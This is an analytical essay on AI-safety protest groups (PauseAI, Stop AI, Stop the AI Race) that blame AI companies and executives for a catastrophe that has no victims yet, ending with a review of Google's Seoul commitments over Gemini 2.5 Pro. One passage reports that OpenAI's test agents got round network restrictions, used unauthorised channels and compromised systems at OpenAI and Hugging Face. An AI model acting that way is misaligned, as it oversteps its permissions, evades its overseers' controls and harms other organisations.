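# Naming AI companies and executives as perpetrators when no victims exist yet

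## Why campaigns against AI catastrophe have accused parties but no victims

Several protest and advocacy groups founded since 2023 want to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems, because they think such systems could escape human control and kill a great many people, possibly everyone. More than 1,000 experts and public figures, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that could outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the dangers they list include economic upheaval, loss of human control and human extinction. The campaign groups direct much of their anger at the few companies that develop the most capable general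 models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Campaigns against AI catastrophe have no victims to present, because nobody has yet died from humanity losing control of a superintelligence. The people such an event would harm are absent victims, whom no campaign can name, show or invite to speak. A movement against a dangerous drug, by contrast, can put a bereaved parent on the platform, and a road-safety charity can read out the names of last year's dead. Left-wing organisers have a maxim for this, "center the most impacted", which Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First defends in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* on the practical grounds that those people will fight the hardest.

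There is a long-standing reason to expect that this matters. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. The post office, he wrote, will fill up with nickels and dimes for her. Then he imagined a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and a few more patients will die of preventable causes, and he expected few people to reach for their chequebooks. The girl is an identified life; the patients are statistical lives. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to give more help to one specific person than to unnamed or statistical people in equal need. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, illustrate it with Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a well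 in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. Similar sums spent on preventive care for children, they note, could save hundreds of lives. ("Claimed" is the right word, since experimenters have had trouble isolating the effect.)

Jenni and Loewenstein list four ways in which identified victims differ from statistical ones, and the potential victims of an AI catastrophe resemble statistical victims in three of them. They are not vivid, their deaths are not certain, and the decision about helping them comes before the disaster. The fourth difference is the share of the group at risk. People are more alarmed by 120 deaths among the 120 aboard one plane than by 120 deaths among the millions who fly in a year. Extinction would by definition kill the whole group, but it is far from obvious that anyone reacts to the whole of humanity as they would to a planeload.

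The possible victims of an AI catastrophe are also less certain than Schelling's hospital patients. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes statistical victims as indeterminate, because who they will be is not yet settled. Some hospital patients will surely die, and the only open question is which ones, but people dispute whether AI will have any victims at all.

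Jenni and Loewenstein argue that people can readily see who is responsible once something has gone wrong, whereas before the event the possibility of blame is "almost absent". If so, a campaign that names perpetrators now is doing it when blame is hardest to assign. Small and Loewenstein explain that nobody can predict, and take responsibility for, every tragedy that might occur. That explanation fits the AI companies badly, because some of their leaders have predicted an AI catastrophe. "It's the lab CEOs themselves that [say] the risk is real," the protest organiser Michaël Trazzi told reporters, in remarks that Futurism carried.

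Because an AI catastrophe has no victims yet, many campaigns focus on a culprit instead. This is villain framing, which presents a problem as the doing of a blameworthy person or organisation rather than a process, an accident or a shared failure. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a coalition protest on 20 October 2026, is a clear case. It says that the people should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs", and under the heading "In their own words" it quotes someone who puts the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%. The page uses this quote from the accused side where most campaigns would use testimony from the injured.

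Campaigns can use the same testimony without casting the executives as villains. The campaign group ControlAI presents Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as witnesses to the danger, alongside independent scientists. It asks for coordination so that nobody anywhere creates superintelligence.

### What "no victims yet" means in late 2026

The phrase "no victims" is easy to misread, because AI has already harmed people. Transformer lists first-generation graduates struggling in a job market that makes less and less sense, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi viewing traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. It says these people are the least represented in the AI safety community. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes an old split between campaigners who fear for humanity's existence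 and those who object to immediate harms.

McCoy thinks the two camps have the same complaint. He calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a disease, by which he means billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. If he is right, the movement does have victims but has left them out. But he links the two harms through who holds power, so a moderator in Nairobi is still not a casualty of runaway AI.

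AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have harmed organisations too. Albeu's *Protestë në Londër për frenimin e IA-së së avancuar* reports that during internal testing at OpenAI in July 2026, agents got round network restrictions, used unauthorised communication channels and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to Fortune (2026).

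That is a complete, ordinary accusation, with a named injured party, a date and a report to the police. OpenAI called the incident a warning about the risks of increasingly capable agents and paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But Hugging Face suffered a computer intrusion, not a small instance of the extinction that campaigners warn of. Campaigners can use the intrusion as evidence that developers lose control of their systems, which is one step in the argument that a catastrophe is coming.

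A forecast of catastrophe may still work as a trigger event, which *Go mobilize*, a comparison of AI protest with the European campaign against genetically modified crops, describes as an event that shifts public opinion quickly. Volunteer sign-ups at the campaign group PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His forecast coincided with far more sign-ups than the Hugging Face intrusion, even though only the intrusion had an injured party. The comparison is rough, because PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and Coxon's warning followed a summer of alarming news.

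Some speakers describe their audience as the potential victims. At a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November 2026, Trazzi told about 150 people that American and Chinese companies could soon build an AI able to kill everyone there, including himself (Zougla, *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*, 2026). This identifies people who might die, but none of them has been harmed yet.

### The groups and those they blame

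PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, campaigns lawfully for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. It now has groups in 17 countries, and Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024, after leaving PauseAI. Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attempted firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026, and both said the suspect had never been a member.

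Trazzi's movement, Stop the AI Race, asks for a conditional pause. It wants the chief executive of each major AI company to commit publicly to stop developing frontier models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Robin Sloan, who marched with the group in San Francisco, wrote that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general but came because the companies could conceivably meet this demand. Pull the Plug, a British group of about 300 members that started in January 2026, takes direct action such as interrupting industry dinners. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, is one of several watchdogs that record AI companies' safety promises and publicise cases where the companies appear to have broken them.

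These groups often blame a company and sometimes a named executive. The *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind, alleging that it had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without honouring earlier commitments. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

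Ordinary employees are a more delicate target. When Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, his statement called on the company's "management, directors and employees" to do everything in their power to stop the race (*Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*). This is more an appeal than an accusation, but it implies that they bear some responsibility. Employees may also be allies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could throttle AI development.

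The race to develop AI also has no individual culprit. A former software engineer explained at the November rally that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. PauseAI likewise writes in its *Theory of Change* that it expects no single company or country to pause, because the first to develop a new AI stands to gain so much. This diagnosis is awkward for campaigners because the people they accuse share it. Axios describes a consensus among the people building AI that no lab can risk slowing down alone, and a company can offer that as its excuse. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, rejected this excuse from the chief executives who had signed the petition, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

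Campaigners often treat AI companies as a single target. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys, when all of them take part in the same "race to the bottom". He blames every company for the race, but PauseAI, a separate organisation, does not expect any single company to pause. The conditional pause avoids this difficulty because each executive only has to promise to stop if rivals stop too. Executives who refuse to promise even that can no longer use the race as an excuse.

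### Imposing risk, breaking promises, deceiving the public

The campaigns make three different charges, and each needs a different kind of proof. The most serious is that the companies are imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. Stop AI, in a document calling for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, alleges that OpenAI "is knowingly risking everyone's lives". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes a critic at the India AI Impact Summit who compared the companies' conduct to "Russian roulette with every human being on earth", though he was rebuking the governments that allow it. This charge doesn't require a casualty, but it does require a credible estimate of the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded part of the charge in September 2026, when he wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to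 keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The industry usually answers that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so governments should bind all of them at once.

A broken promise is much easier to prove, because the breach has already happened and the evidence is two documents, the original commitment and whatever replaced it. Anthropic, for example, loosened its own safety policy in 2026, and Fortune (2026) judged that the change left the company significantly less constrained by its own rules. The company replied that it was responding pragmatically to a changed political and competitive landscape and had not given in to market pressure. The new policy commits it to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. A critic can make this charge without taking a view on whether AI will kill anyone, so the charge alone cannot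 show that the broken promise put anyone in danger.

Campaigners borrow most often from older fights when they accuse AI companies of deceiving the public. De Simone recalls that Exxon "knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels" and concludes that nobody should let an industry set the narrative. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because Exxon allegedly played down a danger it knew about, whereas Anthropic has told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". A campaigner who wants to prove deception therefore has to look elsewhere, perhaps at what a company claims about its safeguards. PauseAI's website makes a more modest complaint, which describes open recklessness rather than deception. It says the companies admit they do not know how to control what they are building and ask the world to trust that they will work it out on the way.

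People who agree about the danger disagree about whether and how to accuse AI companies. One group would accuse the companies and their executives, because it believes that knowingly endangering everyone is wrong even before anyone is harmed, and that the public will not act against a danger unless someone is blamed for it. A second group would hold each company to the specific promises it has made, without judging its character or motives. A third would avoid antagonizing the industry, because many of the people best placed to make AI safer work in it, and a campaign that treats them as villains may lose their help.

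## The case for accusing the companies and the people who run them

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes perhaps the bluntest case for treating AI developers as wrongdoers. In 2023 he entered an essay in a forecasting contest about whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, by 2043. He thought most forecasters had overlooked the chance that the public would come to see AI as evil. He argued that a strong enough moral backlash could slow the technology more than the harshest regulation. He took no position in the essay on whether that would be good.

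He later took a position in a forum comment, urging people who fear AI to start the stigmatising themselves. He wrote that warnings about abstract risks are not enough and that campaigners need the courage to "label other people evil when they're doing evil things". Part of his reasoning is that a campaigner who says the AI industry is gambling with every child's life, but speaks politely of the people in charge, sounds insincere to most listeners. When parents learn that someone is threatening their children, they denounce that person and rally others against them.

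Miller wants to shame chief executives, developers, investors and the industry's public defenders. He includes the companies' safety researchers, whose work he dismisses as public relations. Later he would offer all of them "a path towards redemption", in which they could blow the whistle on their former employers, tell the public what they had seen and join the fight against superintelligence. His plan needs this offer because people have little reason to quit if the public will despise them either way.

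### How stigma is supposed to slow AI

Miller's essay and comment together give an argument with four premises:

1. The leaders of the AI companies know that what they are building might kill everyone.
2. They go on building it.
3. Moral stigma makes it costlier to work for these companies, invest in them or lend them a good name.
4. If those costs rise far enough, development slows.

Campaigners again rely on the leaders' own words for the first premise. When Stop AI chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025, Sam Kirchner said through a bullhorn that the company was trying to build "something that they admit could kill us all", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Anthropic gave campaigners more material when it acknowledged, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November 2026, that letting AI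 systems design their own successors without supervision would not be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. That falls short of a confession, since the same prospectus discusses policy changes meant to keep humans in control.

The charge of knowing about the danger is also easiest to bring against the companies that talk about it most. It is much harder to bring against Meta, whose chief executive complained, in remarks carried by The Next Web, of a discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom". An accuser would have to argue that he ought to know better, which is a charge of negligence. Miller accuses Meta too, listing its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis as men "buying people's souls", by which he means that they pay their staff enough to ignore their qualms.

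In Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, Guido Reichstadter combines the first two premises by accusing the companies of "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". The companies usually defend themselves by saying they are caught in a race. Miller answers that people pass moral judgment on people, not on "Moloch", a nickname for runaway competition that nobody controls. That may well be how the public thinks, but it doesn't show that the public would be right. An executive who would stop if his rivals did is not obviously as guilty as one who would carry on regardless.

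Miller expects stigma to hurt recruitment most directly. AI researchers have high pay and status, and he imagines the status vanishing as parents, partners and landlords turn away from anyone in the field. He argues that AI researchers, unlike scientists in controversial areas such as behaviour genetics, have not learned to live with hostility, and that they could easily find well-paid work in video games or cybersecurity.

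He thinks investors would follow, because many of them already avoid tobacco and weapons and could add AI. He also thinks moral disgust spreads by association, so hatred of a laboratory such as DeepMind would extend to all of Google. Chip suppliers, cloud providers and law firms would then avoid the companies too. He thinks legislators would find it easier to pass bans, and that an international agreement would become possible if the public in both the United States and China were alarmed.

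So far investors have not done this. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 with protesters outside both its office and the Nasdaq exchange, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. But Miller was describing worldwide revulsion, which a march by a few hundred people doesn't test. Even worldwide revulsion would slow AI only if nobody else funded it. Miller concedes that contrarian investors might buy shunned AI companies cheaply, though he expects them to lose heavily if the stigma lasts. Governments that want AI for their armies might also fund it, and they would presumably be harder to shame than pension funds.

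Miller's essay also doesn't fully support his comment's case for a campaign without victims. In 2023 he predicted that mass unemployment, sexual abuses such as deepfake pornography, and killings by hacked cars or drones would trigger a backlash. All of these harm identifiable people, and he expected the backlash to start with their anger. In his comment, he asks campaigners to stigmatise the industry over extinction before people are angry about those harms. One of his own precedents, the ban on chemical weapons, came after the world had seen what mustard gas did to soldiers. Human cloning is a better precedent, because governments banned it before anyone had produced a human clone.

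People who share Miller's view of the danger disagree about how far the accusation should go. One participant in the same discussion would tell a researcher that "the work you're doing is evil" but would not call the researcher evil. He thought a researcher could still gradually change his mind after hearing his work condemned, but that calling him evil would end the conversation. Another worried about being wrong, because an apology would not undo ostracism. An OpenAI alignment researcher, one of the intended targets, doubted that the tactic would work. Miller replied that a decade of open conversation and polite persuasion had failed, and that the time to polarise people is while campaigners still have some leverage. He rules out violence, which he thinks almost always damages its own cause.

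### Protest at the companies' doors

Stop AI made the accusation without conditions when it blockaded OpenAI's headquarters on a Saturday in February 2025, while the offices were closed. The group wanted OpenAI shut down and a permanent government ban on AGI. Police arrested three protesters on suspicion of trespassing, and OpenAI made no comment at the time, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

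Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He called on the company's management, directors and employees to stop "their reckless actions which are harming our society" and to repair the harm already done, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). On the first day he delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to end the race. When Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days, he described the industry as a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race, protected by corrupt governments, according to UnHerd.

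Michaël Trazzi started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter began his, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. His demand was milder than Reichstadter's. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Trazzi thought enough such statements would produce "global coordination around a pause".

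This became the conditional pause that Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, demands. It works only if each company would prefer to stop as long as the others did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it the companies lack only confidence in one another. If each company would instead prefer to keep building while its rivals stood still, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to them, and each has a reason to break a promise to stop together. Trazzi is asking the executives to declare publicly that they are in an assurance game.

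An executive would risk very little by making the declaration, so it would prove little. A company could promise to stop when all its rivals credibly did, but expect never to have to because one rival would refuse or nobody could check. Verification is a serious obstacle, since outsiders cannot easily see a training run inside a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* gives this as a reason for scepticism about AI treaties, and it applies equally to a pact between companies.

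On 11 July 2026, Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), Trazzi led chants of expletives against Altman and Amodei, then told the crowd, "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop." These messages don't quite contradict each other, because a protester can accept that Altman cannot end the race alone and still blame him for not making an easy promise. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported that passers-by filmed the march from balconies and restaurant patios. But they probably heard the insults more clearly than the remark about other people stopping.

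Trazzi's group also wanted an international agreement, covering China, to halt the training of larger models while leaving existing ones in use. Researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety. Some of the marchers' signs had little to do with either demand. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) records signs reading "Stop slop", "Survival over profits" and "AI is a weapon of mass destruction", and a banner outside OpenAI reading "AI is not inevitable". *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Robin Sloan, 2026) praises the "elegance" of the conditional demand.

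After the march, the group planned to stand outside Anthropic every day until the company met its demands. One of the protesters there, Hunter Glenn, had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer began using AI tools. Although he could have protested as a victim, he told reporters that he worried more about the threat to civilisation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI* (2026).

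By September the group was appealing to people other than chief executives. On the 17th its members marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports that they also called on employees of both companies to quit and push for international limits. This resembles Miller's path to redemption, but without the period of shame he would require first. Trazzi even spoke in favor of industry leaders, saying they had asked the US government for regulation and been rebuffed. Little of this reached local television viewers. The summary of *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes the marchers only as expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence".

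The protest outside OpenAI on 20 October was part of a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable, the coalition that organised it, wanted legislation from Congress and a freeze on AI development. Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. Protesters accused the industry of taking power and resources, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", as KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported. An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke at the OpenAI protest.

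Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November brought the different styles of accusation together on one day. Outside its headquarters, protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human intervention. Much of their anger went to the practice. Signs read "RSI - Really stupid idea", and the crowd chanted "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace", according to Africanews' *US* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

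The speakers were harsher. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier, said that "the companies are the problem". IBTimes UK reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, compared autonomous AI development to the project of "a comic book supervillain mad scientist". But Coxon also wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with its rivals for a complete ban, which gives a company he accused a large part in the remedy.

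Later that day members of Stop AI blocked the office entrance, and police arrested about four people. In New York, several more arrests followed a protest outside the Nasdaq under the slogan "Stop Tech Oligarchs". Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* reported that the organisers there, who were angry about wealth, warned that pension funds would carry the losses if an AI bubble burst. A campaign could then name the people who had lost money.

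Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on about 23 November. He promised to stop if any one of his eight conditions was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). He wanted Anthropic to give up recursive self-improvement (RSI), spend its money lobbying for a treaty between two governments and warn its users directly about its product. "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days," he told reporters. This is a small-scale example of Miller's third premise, with one man trying to make it harder for a company to keep its good reputation. He planned to move on to OpenAI.

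| Date | Organisers | Where | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Reichstadter; Trazzi and Sheremet | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Stop frontier development (in London, if rivals also stop) | Three hunger strikers |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, London | Slow down; citizens' assemblies on AI | 300 at the peak; organisers claimed 500 over the day (Transformer) |
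| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Conditional pause | From "a few dozen" to "a couple hundred" (Transformer); nearly 200 (Futurism) |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Conditional pause; treaty | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall, San Francisco | Pause; treaty | About two dozen (Torrez); "dozens" (Africanews) |
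| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable | OpenAI, San Francisco | Freeze; action by Congress | About two dozen (KQED) |
| 19 November 2026 | Ban RSI; Stop AI | Anthropic, San Francisco | Ban on RSI | About three dozen by 11:00 (UA.News); more than 100 (IBTimes UK) |
| From about 23 November 2026 | Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco | Any one of eight conditions | One hunger striker, then two (Tom's Hardware) |

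Some of the gaps between these counts probably come from timing, since a crowd of three dozen at 11:00 can grow past 100 by the afternoon. The day of the week may also matter. The San Francisco marches in March and July fell on Saturdays, while the two smallest gatherings were on a Thursday and a Tuesday. Even the highest count, 500 in London, falls far short of the mass revulsion that Miller's argument depends on.

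### What the companies have said and done

The companies have mostly not replied to the protesters. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to the hunger strikes of 2025, according to UnHerd. *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately answer KALW's request for comment when members of Stop AI sang outside the company two days before its stock market debut. Stop the AI Race had also received no direct answer to its demand by the July march. The closest it could cite was a January 2026 interview in which a Bloomberg journalist raised the idea of a collective pause with Hassabis, who replied, "I think so."

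In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, and proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to do it. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*). Anthropic's statement is close in spirit to the conditional pause, but it is weaker because it supports having the option to pause without promising to use it.

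In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) traced their agreement to the days after Coxon's resignation, not to any march. Amodei proposed that the leading companies, with government help, agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He thought an international "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder to get than a ban on obviously dangerous uses. By November, protesters outside his office were demanding a complete ban on the AI development he had proposed to slow.

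Then, on 30 November, the eighth day of Callender's strike, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. This went further than the conditional pause in that Anthropic did not wait for its rivals, but it fell well short in other respects, since the delay covered one model and smaller internal research continued. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company needed the time to strengthen the model's safeguards and denied that any safety incident had caused the delay. The timing alone is no evidence that the protesters influenced him. Two days later, Callender was still outside, on the tenth day of his strike, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

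## The case for holding companies to their own promises

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held what was then its biggest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, with the message "Stick to your commitments". PauseAI told supporters that its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI, but that day it asked Google only to keep its promises.

Campaigners who use a broken-promise narrative accuse a company of breaking its own public commitment, and they don't attack its character. The accusation concerns specific conduct that anyone can check. For example, people can find out whether Google published a report without deciding whether Demis Hassabis is a bad man.

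Accusing a company of breaking its own promise suits a cause without victims, because campaigners can date the breach. PauseAI conceded that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction". That would badly weaken a charge of endangering everyone's lives, but it doesn't weaken the charge that Google broke its promise. Google also chose the standard itself, so it can't easily call it unreasonable.

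A promise is also made to someone, who exists now and can complain. When the companies made their pledges in 2024, the British prime minister said these would "ensure the world's leading AI companies will provide transparency and accountability", according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024*. British legislators can therefore ask what became of the pledges without waiting for anyone to get hurt, though whether breaking a promise is as serious as imposing a risk of death is a separate question. A government that receives a safety report late, however, will not attract the sympathy and donations that Schelling's six-year-old girl would.

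PauseAI argues that if companies can ignore their commitments while the risks are low, nobody will be able to hold them to account once AI threatens everyone's existence and competition is fiercer. This is plausible but hard to test. A company that is careless about paperwork for a chatbot might still take a promise about a dangerous model seriously.

### What Google promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the UK government published them on 21 May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, four of which bear on Google's case.

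| Paragraph | What the companies undertake | What leaves them room |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider the results of internal and external evaluations | External results count only "as appropriate"; no definition of deploying |
| IV | Go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below set thresholds, and "in the extreme" not at all | Each company sets its own thresholds |
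| VII | Be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other paragraphs | Exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details; no deadline |
| VIII | Explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks | No deadline |

The companies also affirmed some current best practices, including external red-teaming (letting outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses) and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do.

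Google had made similar promises before. In July 2023 it agreed at the White House to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It also accepted a G7 code of conduct that October (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

### From the release to the reply

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety testing. Within days it had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME. On 2 April a spokesperson told reporters that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card (a developer's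 description of a model and its testing) because the release was experimental. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card is only a few pages long and reports five automated measurements of safety, tone and obedience to instructions, all relative to an older Gemini model. Google said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and it mentioned no outside testers. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

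On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. In an update on 9 May, Google reported that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, the points at which Google thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model's ability to help with cyberattacks had triggered an early warning, and Google was preparing a response that included more frequent testing. The new card mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it gave only Google's internal results. Google's staff left the open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks to the outside testers, whose findings the card omitted.

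PauseAI took this record to King's Cross, where its members staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's office. According to Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, the organiser, Ella Hughes, said the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, warned that things would turn out bad, "bad as in kill you and your kids". Paragraph VIII contains nothing about that. A mock trial is also an odd choice for a campaign that means to avoid judging character, since a trial has a defendant. Google replied that it was committed to developing AI safely and that it continued "to evolve our model testing and reporting".

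PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their MPs. By 29 August, 60 parliamentarians had signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), among them the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. The list has since grown to 63, from more than ten parties. The letter alleged "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state which government agencies and independent groups tested each release, and when.

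Google denied any breach. A spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The checks included some by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. But Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release, and it named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Reporters had been unable to get these facts from Google in April.

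### Did Google break the text?

Google owed an assessment on 25 March only if an "experimental" release counts as a deployment. Once anyone could use the model for free, it was hard to argue that it didn't. Croft compared the release to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes don't work.

Paragraph I required Google to assess the risks before deployment, and Google says it did, but outsiders cannot check this. In the April card, Google wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release". It dropped those words from the same sentence in the May card, perhaps only because the card now covered two versions of the model. The missing outside tests are a more serious problem. The words "as appropriate" let Google decide whether to arrange them, but Google has its own rule for deciding. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that outside groups review its most capable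 models, those with the largest jumps in capability. By that rule, external testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro was appropriate, and Google did arrange it. But the testing described in the report concentrated on the May preview, weeks after the public got the model.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, which seems right. PauseAI was less careful in an invitation to the protest, which claimed that Google had pledged testing with independent evaluators "before release", a firmer commitment than the signed text makes. Such slips hurt a campaign that depends on quoting the other side accurately.

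Nothing public suggests a breach of paragraph IV. Google reported that the model stayed below its critical levels, and outsiders know about the cyber warning because Google disclosed it.

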